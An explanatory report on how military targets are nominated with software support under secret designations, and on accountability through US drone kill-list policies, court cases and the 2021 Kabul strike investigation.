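# Accountability for automated target nomination under secret designations

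## How people and places are put forward as targets

Target nomination is the step in military planning at which someone proposes a person, vehicle or place for attack, before others vet and approve the choice. Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly use software for part of this work. These decision-support systems gather data and recommend or rank targets, but a human decides whether to attack. A nomination often rests on a designation, an official decision that a group, person or place belongs to a class that a state's forces may attack. Governments frequently classify the designation or the criteria behind it. When a strike turns out to be wrong, accountability then depends largely on reviewability, which is whether anyone outside the chain of decision can find out why the attackers chose that target and test their reasons.

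### From intelligence to attack

The United States has published much of its targeting procedure, so the path from raw intelligence to an attack is easiest to follow there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction since replaced by a newer edition, includes a sample file on a fictional company. In the file, ABC Shipping Company is a $14 billion business with headquarters in Paris and Beijing that secretly moves rifles and grenade launchers for a terrorist group named BadPeople.

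In a real case, the first hint might be an intercepted call or an odd shipping manifest. An analyst then opens an electronic target folder for the firm and gives it an identifying number. The folder must state what the firm does for the enemy, because American doctrine counts something as a target only if it performs a function for the adversary. (NATO defines the word more broadly, and the United States has entered a formal reservation.) The folder also covers how losing the firm would affect the group, which parts of the firm are critical, and which intelligence reports support all this. In the specimen, the critical parts are phones, servers, email and bank accounts. ABC Shipping is an organisation, one of five types of target alongside facilities, individuals, equipment and virtual targets. To bomb one of the firm's warehouses, a command would have to develop the warehouse as a separate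 target, a facility, with its own coordinates and an image showing its boundary.

American officers use the word "nomination" at two points in targeting. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general manual on joint targeting, an entity becomes a "target development nomination" as soon as someone identifies it as a potential target. Much later, the land, sea or air component nominates finished targets for attack during a set period of operations. Software that finds new suspects works around the first point, where the decision is whether to open a target folder on someone.

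The intelligence agencies then vet the target by reading the folder and voting. In the fictional case of ABC Shipping, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concurred, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, abstained, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, concurred with a comment. Its analysts recommended changing the label "Unidentified Area" to "Recreation Area" on a graphic from July 2008, almost four years before the vote in April 2012. They also recommended listing the place among the collateral damage considerations, which are the civilians and civilian property that an attack might harm. The case fairly illustrates the purpose of vetting, which is for a reader with other information to catch something that the folder's author missed. In the 2018 manual, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting as optional.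 A commander asks for it when there is a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised the target, or when civilians may also use the target, and the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

Legal review in this cycle happens mainly during validation, not in a phase of its own. During validation, a board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders setting out when and against whom forces may use force. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the board and must be available at every level of command. The value of that advice depends on who gives it and how freely they can give it. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct, and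 abolished "civilian environment teams", which worked to limit harm to civilians. The staff who build the target folders receive little legal training. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) includes one dedicated hour on the law of war in a course of about 64 hours.

A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. Schools, hospitals and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. Planners then choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and send a ranked list to the joint force commander, who approves, changes or rejects it. Targets with especially high expected civilian harm go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The unit that receives the order plans the mission, confirms the target's identity and attacks. Afterwards analysts assess the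 damage to the target, how the munition performed, the collateral damage and whether to attack again, but none of these assessments is a review of the nomination itself.

### Where software comes in

This cycle already used automation by 2018, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed programs that pair weapons with targets, a "Joint Targeting Toolbox" that helps staff develop and nominate targets, and a shared intelligence database that holds all the target lists and no-strike lists. The database copies itself across hundreds of nodes worldwide, so a mistaken entry for a building is copied too.

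The Joint Chiefs also saw a danger, using weather data as their example. The data can pass from machine to machine until it reaches someone who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it, and who then takes a risk on outdated information. Much the same problem arises with data about a building's current use or a man's membership of an armed group.

Newer systems rely on machine learning, and what they produce depends on where they are used in the cycle. An object detector takes drone video or a satellite image and draws a box around something, with a label such as "truck" and usually a confidence figure. A classifier takes records about people, such as phone data, and scores each person on how closely they resemble known members of a group. A recommendation system ranks candidates so that staff start at the top. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence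 in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, also includes large language models that summarise intelligence from several sources and generate courses of action. None of these outputs is a finding that someone is a lawful target. But a score at the front of the folder shapes what the analyst looks for, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

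The use of a tool can also change over time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point to Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video but which its operators later used for targeting, so a legal review of the original tool might not cover its current use. Software now also has a role after strikes. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

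### Fast targets, unnamed people and fixed sites

The warehouse would be a case of deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target in advance and have time to build the folder. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter or a wanted man who switches on his phone. Officers then work through six quick steps, called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Validation, which includes a legal check, still takes place before the attack. But if the aircraft that detects something also carries weapons, it can handle the whole sequence, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targets but concede that analysts may know these targets in less detail.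 Fewer people therefore have a chance to notice a wrong detection.

The typical mistake also depends on what the folder describes. If it names a person, the attackers have to be right about what he has done and that the figure on the screen is him. If he has lent his phone to his brother, the identification fails even though the file is accurate. In a signature strike, the attackers choose people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing their names, so the case depends entirely on reading that behaviour correctly. Men with rifles loading a truck may be fighters, or they may be guards in a district where most men own a rifle. Afterwards, even an honest investigator has no name to compare with a list, so an error is hard to establish.

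Fixed sites have a different weakness, because information about them can become outdated. A building that was a barracks when an analyst last looked at it may now have another use. A 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction required staff to recheck target graphics every five years in deliberate planning, unless other rules or operational needs required it sooner. In a crisis, staff were to recheck all relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations began.

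### Three things a state can keep secret

The general targeting procedure is largely public, but the contents of target folders are not. For instance, the Joint Targeting School's syllabus is openly available, although students need a SECRET clearance to take the course. In those folders, a state may classify the list of designated groups or persons, the criteria for inclusion, or the evidence and model used to apply the criteria to a particular case.

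If the list is secret, people cannot learn that they are on it, challenge their listing or avoid others who are on it. After a strike, a family cannot find out whether the dead man was the intended target or a bystander. A legislature may not know which groups its armed forces regard as the enemy.

A government can also publish the list but keep the criteria secret. Suppose its rule counts anyone who rents a room to a fighter as a member of the fighter's group. A lawyer who could read that rule would object to it without needing to know anything about an individual case, and the objection would apply to every nomination that relied on the rule. Keeping the criteria secret prevents this kind of challenge, which is probably the easiest for an outsider to make.

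Even when the list and the criteria are both public, the evidence or the model may still be secret. Outsiders can then accept the rule without knowing whether it fitted the facts. They also cannot calculate how often the system errs, because that requires a record of the cases it flagged and the truth about each one. Classification is only part of the obstacle. Human Rights Watch distinguishes it and companies' trade secrets from four other sources of opacity: models that leave no human-readable reasoning, missing information about the data, the interaction of many components, and poor documentation or training. Declassification would not help an analyst who has every clearance but still cannot work out why the model gave a man a score of 0.9.

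### The law on choosing targets

Under the basic rule of distinction, parties to an armed conflict may attack fighters and military objectives, but may not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States reads "contribution" broadly to include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort as well as those the enemy fights with. Many lawyers dispute that reading. The choice of reading also affects software, because a program that looks for businesses that sustain a war will flag far more objects than one that looks for arms depots.

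Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and regain it when they stop. Direct participation includes planting a bomb but not selling food to the bomber. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a further test for non-state armed groups. Under this test, members whose continuous combat function is to take a direct part in hostilities may be attacked at any time, even while asleep, but recruiters and financiers without such a function remain civilians. The United States has not accepted that limit and treats people as targetable if they are formally or functionally part of a hostile group. The disagreement matters for any system that infers membership from contacts or travel, because a group's financier and its commander may well phone the same people.

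Attackers are often unsure whether a person or place is a lawful target. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to treat a person as a civilian (Article 50(1)) and to presume that a place with a normal civilian purpose, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action (Article 52(3)). The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it is not a party. It accepts some of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states through their practice, but for years it rejected these presumptions. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon quoted both articles but denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) series. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that a presumption would demand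 more certainty than combat allows.

The Pentagon changed its position on 31 July 2023, when it revised its law of war manual. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) describes the revised manual as establishing a presumption of civilian status. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, said that the new version gave "greater clarity". No later revision is known.

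A military lawyer writing in the same Lieber Institute series objected that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that an adviser cannot say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. The objection is a good one, and it is stronger when a machine supplies a number. A score of 0.8 does not make a man's case clear, because the adviser has no threshold to compare it with. The score may not even mean an 80 per cent chance of anything.

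Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. Attackers must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. This judgment assumes that they have identified the target correctly. If the supposed commander is a shopkeeper, killing him brings none of the military advantage they weighed against the expected civilian harm.

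Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and is neither civilian nor under special protection. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. American doctrine contains its own duties of precaution, including the duty to cancel.

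Human Rights Watch argues that a military that adopts a fast, AI-assisted method cannot excuse itself by saying it lacked time to verify targets. This seems right when the attacker set the pace, but the argument is weaker when the enemy did, as with a missile launcher that is about to fire.

### Measuring errors and answering for them

Legal duties apply to each attack, but engineers judge a system over many cases. Among people and objects that are not valid targets, the false positive rate is the share that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people and objects that are valid targets. The base rate is the share of valid targets in the population the system searches. When the base rate is very low, a system with a tiny false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This problem became prominent with SKYNET, an NSA classifier for finding couriers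 in Pakistan. A commander looking at one flagged man needs to know the precision, which a low false positive rate does not guarantee.

There are several kinds of accountability, and a state can offer one while refusing the others. Explanation means giving the reasons for choosing a target in enough detail for another person to test them. Correction means repairing the entry, the criteria or the software so the same mistake does not happen again. Correction is the easiest kind to combine with secrecy because officials with clearances can do it in private, but outsiders then have to trust that it was done.

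Compensation means payment or other help for the injured and for the families of the dead. A state can pay without admitting fault, but it must first accept that its strike hit these people and that they were civilians, and a secret list can keep a family from ever getting that acknowledgment. Punishment requires proof of what a particular person knew and did. Software makes this harder to prove because it spreads the decision across programmers, analysts and commanders. The responsibility of the state itself is a separate legal question.

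## United States drone kill lists and the lawsuits against them

In the U.S. drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia after 2001, people did most of the choosing of whom to kill. Analysts wrote files on suspects, and officials in Washington argued over them. At first the government kept the list, the criteria and the evidence secret, so these campaigns give a fair idea of how secrecy affects accountability before software adds to the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*, the "kill list", as it is colloquially known, covers people whom officials consider proper subjects for killing or capture under the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks.

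### The 2013 guidance, step by step

The White House's top-secret *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out President Barack Obama's rules for killings and captures outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities", roughly the recognised battlefields. Before anyone could nominate a suspected bomb-maker in Yemen, for example, an operating agency, in practice the military or the CIA, needed an approved plan for such operations. The plan stated the objectives, the legal basis, the aircraft and how long the authority would last. Lawyers and two committees of senior officials reviewed the plan, and the President decided whether to approve it.

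Any department on the Deputies Committee, a panel of second-ranking national security officials, could then suggest the bomb-maker as a target, but only an operating agency could formally nominate him, once its general counsel had confirmed that he would be a lawful target. The agency wrote a profile of him from intelligence the agencies had shared, and had to note gaps and contradictory reports. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment, and Justice Department lawyers gave their views.

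Deputies from eight departments and agencies discussed the file. The man had to be a lawful target and, as a matter of policy, also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". The deputies had to take account of credible information that cast doubt on this threat. They also considered whether something short of killing would deal with it. If the heads of the departments all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after notifying the President. If they disagreed, or if the man was an American, the President decided. Officials were to review the approved names every year.

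Before a strike, the agency needed "near certainty" that the bomb-maker was present and that the attack would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local authorities could not or would not deal with him, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. Within 48 hours of the strike, it had to send the White House a written account of its reasons, the combatants killed and any collateral damage. Selected members of Congress received an update on the approved names at least every three months.

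On paper, this review was more demanding than the ordinary targeting cycle, because a second agency had to assess the nominated man and doubts had to go into his file. But everyone who could stop a nomination worked for the President, and the guidance gave outsiders no enforceable rights. The near-certainty standard was also only as strict as the definition of a non-combatant, which excluded anyone targetable as part of a hostile group. If secret criteria counted a bomb-maker's driver as a member of such a group, officials could be nearly certain that a strike would kill no non-combatants and still expect it to kill the driver.

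The President could also make exceptions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly exempted CIA strikes in Pakistan from the imminent-threat rule.

### People without names

The procedure involved much less review when the agency did not know whom it was attacking. The CIA had carried out these attacks, known as signature strikes, in Pakistan since 2008, for example on men training at a suspected camp. The 2013 guidance does not use that term, but a separate section covers targets "other than identified" high-value terrorists. The examples left in the released text are vehicle bombs, with or without a driver, and infrastructure such as explosives stores. The same two near-certainty standards applied, but the agency nominated these targets through its own internal process. The deputies reviewed the overall plan but did not see a file on each target.

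Such a judgment failed in January 2015, when the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan, near the Afghan border, without knowing exactly who was inside. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama acknowledged their deaths that April and said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. The White House initially concluded that the operation had followed its guidelines. If so, officials can reach "near certainty" in good faith and still be wrong. The public learned of this case largely because the dead were Western hostages whose governments were looking for them.

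In October 2015 the news site The Intercept published *The Drone Papers*, a set of classified slides on the military's side of the programme. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, had leaked them and later went to prison for it. The slides on Yemen and Somalia date from before the 2013 guidance took effect. They describe how analysts condensed the intelligence on a suspect into a one-page "baseball card", which went up the chain of command to the President. Approval took 58 days on average, and forces then had 60 days to strike. Intercepted communications supplied more than half of the intelligence on these targets, so targeting depended heavily on who was carrying a phone.

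The slides also covered Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, air strikes there killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military recorded the others as "enemy killed in action" and, according to the leaker, kept that label unless evidence later proved it wrong. Under that practice, a strike that killed the wrong person was recorded as a success by default, so the military's own count could not have revealed its mistakes. The figures do not give a civilian death rate, since many of the others may have been fighters. Afghanistan was also a battlefield to which the 2013 guidance did not apply.

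### The rules change, and some become public

Obama published a summary of the standards in May 2013 but kept the full text secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for records in March 2015, and the government released a redacted version of the text on 5 August 2016, according to the ACLU's *Presidential Policy Guidance* (2016). The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) said the text added little about when and where officials could have someone killed, or what intelligence they needed. Outsiders now knew the committee procedure in detail but still could not apply the criteria to a case.

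President Donald Trump replaced the guidance a year later with the White House's *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes* (2017), which was marked for declassification on 31 December 2043. The new rules no longer required that a target pose an imminent threat or that Washington review each name, and they left individual strikes to commanders and agencies working within country plans. The ACLU objected in *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* that the rules treated lethal force as central to American strategy and safeguards as easy to set aside.

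These rules became public only in 2021, after Joe Biden had suspended them and the ACLU and The New York Times had sued for their release. They kept the requirement of "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed, but allowed variations. The Times then reported that Biden's officials had found several country plans that kept near certainty for women and children but accepted a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", for civilian men. Someone who had read only the general rules would have believed that the same standard protected everyone.

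Biden issued his own rules in October 2022, in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, and his administration partly declassified them the next summer. The main change, as Kokotakis (2023) summarised it, was that outside Iraq and Syria, operators again needed the President's permission to strike a suspected militant, as well as near certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

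Trump rescinded that memorandum on 30 January 2025. CBS News disclosed the change in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, in which officials described a directive signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and a wider range of people whom forces could target. The Pentagon gave no formal statement and pointed reporters to Hegseth's one-word post, "Correct", according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025).

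The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), an annual report required by law, confirms more fully that the 2017 rules are back in force. Its entire public entry on the criteria that make a person or group targetable is "No change". That need not contradict the officials who spoke to CBS News, because lawful targeting and policy are separate tests. A president can expose more people to attack by relaxing the policy while leaving the legal criteria unchanged. But the public cannot tell what the criteria are, and the White House did not say whether the country plans with the weaker protection for men have returned.

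### The Al-Aulaqi cases and the 2014 memo

In 2010 newspapers reported that the government had approved the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric who had joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. His father, Nasser al-Aulaqi, made the first serious attempt to challenge a listing in court. He asked a federal court to forbid the killing unless his son posed an imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. He also asked for the criteria officials used when deciding to kill an American citizen.

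Judge John Bates dismissed the suit in December 2010. He found that Nasser lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs in order to sue, because nothing showed that Anwar wanted his father to sue for him or could not go to court himself. He also found that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He did not need to decide on the government's claim of state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recalled Bates's unease in her 2018 ruling in a later case, *Zaidan v. Trump*. Bates had asked why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but, on its own argument, could kill that citizen without that approval.

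American drones killed two US citizens, Anwar al-Aulaqi and Samir Khan, on 30 September 2011. Two weeks later a separate strike killed Anwar's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman. The families sued senior officials personally for damages. In April 2014 Judge Collyer rejected the government's argument that this was a political question. She found that Anwar's family had stated a plausible claim that the killing denied him due process, but that the claims for Khan and Abdulrahman failed because the government had not targeted them and negligence does not violate the due process clause. She dismissed Anwar's claim as well, because no statute allowed such a suit and she would not create a remedy in an area so close to war and foreign policy.

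A request for documents achieved more than either suit. The New York Times and the ACLU had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the Justice Department's legal advice on killing citizens. A trial judge refused to order its release in January 2013, but in April 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a July 2010 memo. The court held that the government had waived its right to keep the legal reasoning secret, because officials had defended the killings in speeches and released a white paper with the same reasoning. The memo came out that June. Readers could then criticise the argument that a wartime killing by public authority was not murder, but the intelligence about al-Aulaqi remained blacked out. Requesters have since used the same law to seek the memo on the 2025 boat strikes. The weakness of the waiver ground is that it gives officials a reason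 not to discuss their legal reasoning in public.

### Two journalists who thought they were on the list

Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem sued in March 2017, when a correction could still help them. Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, worked for Al Jazeera and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A leaked document had shown his name near the top of the output of SKYNET, the NSA classifier. Kareem, an American, reported from rebel-held Syria, where five air strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. They asked the court to declare their listing unlawful, order their names removed and give them a chance to answer the evidence.

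Collyer let Zaidan rely on the leaked document over the government's objection, but in June 2018 she dismissed his claims for lack of standing. He had shown that a program flagged him as a possible terrorist, but not that the program was connected to the kill list. He also had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom American forces had attacked. The ruling is sensible within its limits, but Zaidan needed to show a link between a score and a nomination, and the government classifies that information.

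Collyer allowed Kareem to proceed because she found it plausible that the United States had targeted him. She noted that the government was inconsistent in invoking an exemption for military action "in time of war" while arguing that its role in Syria was too limited to explain the strikes. She ruled that whether officials had been right to list him, or had exceeded their powers, was a political question, but that judges could decide whether the Constitution entitled him to notice and a hearing.

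The government offered to read a written submission from Kareem. He declined and asked to see the information it already had so that he could rebut it. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, and in September 2019 Collyer dismissed the rest of the case, *Kareem v. Haspel*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Kareem had proposed using the criminal courts' procedure for classified evidence, which allows a defendant to receive a summary. Collyer replied that the government must disclose material evidence or drop the charges in a criminal trial, but that the privilege is absolute in a civil suit against the government. Kareem, who feared that the government would kill him, therefore had less access to the evidence than he would have had as a criminal defendant.

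On appeal, Henderson (2021), writing for three judges in *Kareem v. Haspel*, vacated that ruling and ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing, without deciding the state secrets or political question issues. Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out any of the five strikes or that any was aimed at him. His complaint mentioned a Hellfire missile, but his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain it was one. Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same area, the Syrian government had killed many journalists, and Kareem's employer was giving the rebels a platform.

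On these facts, Syria was the more likely attacker, and Henderson's reasoning is hard to fault. But the reasoning would have been the same if Kareem had been on the list. Courts let plaintiffs plead "on information and belief" when the defendant holds the facts, but still require some facts that point to the defendant, and a person targeted by a drone has few ways to get them. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021) reported the end of the case that November. No American court had ruled on whether the two men were on the list or should have been.

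### Suing the state that helps

In August 2012 an American drone strike killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. Their relatives sued in the United States and lost in 2017, when an appeals court treated the case as a political question. They had also sued Germany in 2014, because the signals that control the drones pass through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base there. A court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany had to make sure that the use of the base complied with international law, but a higher court reversed that ruling in 2020.

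The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted more of the principle than American courts had. Under the court's test, as Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. This mandate becomes an enforceable duty if there is a sufficient connection to German public authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically breaking the rules that protect life. Frau and Brunner read the judgment as finding that the relay station provided this connection, but the news site osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left open whether Germany bore any responsibility. On either reading, the family lost because the court did not find a serious danger of systematic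 violations.

The judges gave weight to the German government's legal view, as long as it was defensible, and they found the American reading of the law defensible too. StratPost's *German court rejects Yemeni complaint against U.S. air base supporting drone attacks* reported that they could not establish that the United States had applied unjustifiable criteria. This part of the test is the hardest to meet when targeting is secret, because one wrong strike is not enough and a pattern is difficult to prove when the other state classifies its criteria and most of its strike records. The court does allow evidence from human rights organisations, which helps somewhat. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer with the group that supported the family, argued in the ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the judgment leaves open the possibility of future cases. The court applied the same approach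 in February 2026, when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel.

### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The government made its most careful argument in Kareem's case, in sworn statements by the acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. The officials argued that a man who learns he is on the list can change his habits and escape, and that if he learns what the agencies know about him, he may work out who or what their source was. Disclosing details of air strikes could also hinder operations in Syria. The argument is persuasive for the names of living targets and the sources behind a file. Publicity does not always let a target escape, since the press had reported al-Aulaqi's listing more than a year before drones killed him. But he was already in hiding, and the warning might well have saved a less careful man.

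The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules. The Obama and Biden administrations both released redacted guidance while it was still in force, which they are very unlikely to have done if knowing the standards helped people evade attack. The lower standard for civilian men had no obvious connection to any informant or surveillance method when it became public.

Officials also cite the need for speed. One told the Air Force Times that the 2025 change was a way to improve response times against terrorists. The complaint about delay has some basis, since approvals took an average of 58 days according to the leaked slides, although the 2013 guidance already let the President approve departures from a plan for a "fleeting opportunity". The need for speed is a reason to require fewer signatures before a strike, but not to withhold the criteria or refuse a family an answer years afterwards.

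In July 2016 the director of national intelligence announced that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Outside groups' estimates ranged from about 200 to more than 900. The government said it had better intelligence, which may be true, but it published only totals, not a list of strikes, so nobody outside could find where the counts differed. Obama had ordered officials to publish such totals every year, but Trump revoked that requirement in March 2019.

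## The 2021 Kabul strike and the Pentagon's civilian casualty files

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians. As far as the public record shows, people chose this target from video and intelligence reports, without software that recommends or ranks targets. Reporters investigated within days and later sued for the military's files, so the reasoning behind the strike is unusually well documented. This case and more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria provide a baseline of human error against which to judge targeting software.

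### Eight hours of surveillance

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the command responsible for the region, described what followed in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla, and some pointed to a compound that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, was supposedly using to plan attacks. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones watched the compound.

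At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled up there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for a California-based aid group, who was picking up his boss's laptop. Drones followed him for the next eight hours. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how analysts interpreted his movements, based on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation. They concluded from a package's "careful handling and size" that it held explosives. They thought his "erratic route" matched ISIS-K's instructions for avoiding security cameras. In fact he was driving colleagues to and from work and loading canisters of water to take home. When he pulled into a courtyard that afternoon, a man shut the gate behind the car and someone ran across the yard. One official took both as signs of a staging site for the attack.

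None of this was strong evidence, because an innocent driver would have done much the same. Suppose the analysts had begun with a 10 per cent chance that the driver was a bomber. If every bomber loads something into the car, and nine in ten innocent commuters do too, seeing the driver do so raises the chance only to 11 per cent. Six independent observations, each equally weak, would raise it to about 17 per cent. The car was also weak evidence, because Corollas are extremely common, as the reporter Azmat Khan pointed out in an interview carried by Yellowstone Public Radio (2022).

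The intelligence may have been broadly right, but the fatal error was to apply a warning about a white Corolla to Ahmadi's car. The day after the strike, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the supposed ISIS-K compound. The Times found that the building where Ahmadi stopped was his boss's home, although McKenzie still said in September that the site was definitely associated with ISIS-K.

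McKenzie called the attack "not a rushed strike", but also said the threat left no time to study the "pattern of life", meaning who normally comes and goes at a place. Both statements can be true, because the team had watched one car all day but knew almost nothing about the house where it stopped. According to one person interviewed in the investigation, new intelligence by then indicated that the airport attack had been postponed until the next day, but the team worried about losing the car. The team fired at 4:53, two minutes after Ahmadi arrived.

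The team reported two adult men at the site. A CIA drone detected children, possibly in the car, moments before impact, but the released pages of the investigation do not mention this. Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians finds significant* that a later review found evidence of children there two minutes before launch. The Center for Civilians in Conflict named the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children aged two to seven.

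### The official account and its collapse

On 30 August CNN (2021) broadcast a Pentagon briefing in which Major General Hank Taylor said the strike had hit "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat". He cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign of what the car had carried. On the day of the strike, Central Command had said it was assessing possible civilian casualties but had "no indications at this time".

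Military analysts saw possible civilian casualties on the video within 20 minutes of the strike, and within three hours they had concluded that three children were dead. An officer passed this on to two top commanders in Afghanistan, according to Khan. A later statement that day said that secondary explosions might have caused civilian casualties, but did not mention the three children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

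The New York Times published its reconstruction on 10 September, based on video and interviews with more than a dozen of Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives. It found no evidence of explosives in the car. A week later McKenzie called the strike "a tragic mistake" and said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank. Central Command had finished its own investigation around 10 September, so the press may not have been the only reason for the reversal. But the reporters could reach the house, the employer and the witnesses within days, which was rarely possible after strikes in rural Afghanistan.

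### Findings without punishment

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a further inquiry from Lieutenant General Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public fact sheet, concluded that the strike team had believed the car was a threat. It attributed the mistaken strike to "execution errors", poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs). Said recommended procedures to reduce that bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how teams check for civilians.

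Said found no violation of the law of war. Under that law, attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so killing an innocent man through an honest and reasonable mistake is not in itself a violation. Attackers must still do everything feasible to verify a target, but outsiders cannot check Said's conclusion on that point because his full report is classified. For example, they cannot tell whether the CIA could have passed on its sighting of the children in time. A separate review, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), is also classified.

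It was also hard to hold any one person responsible. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said described "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". Responsibility for a decision can therefore be shared among too many people to blame any one of them, even when no software is involved, and automation bias adds to the problem.

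McKenzie and another senior commander reviewed Said's report and recommended no punishments. Austin accepted their recommendation in December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said process and execution had broken down, and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership as causes. The review arrangement was weak because McKenzie advised on the consequences of a strike for which he had publicly accepted full responsibility. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch (2021) urged Congress to consider reforming the military justice system.

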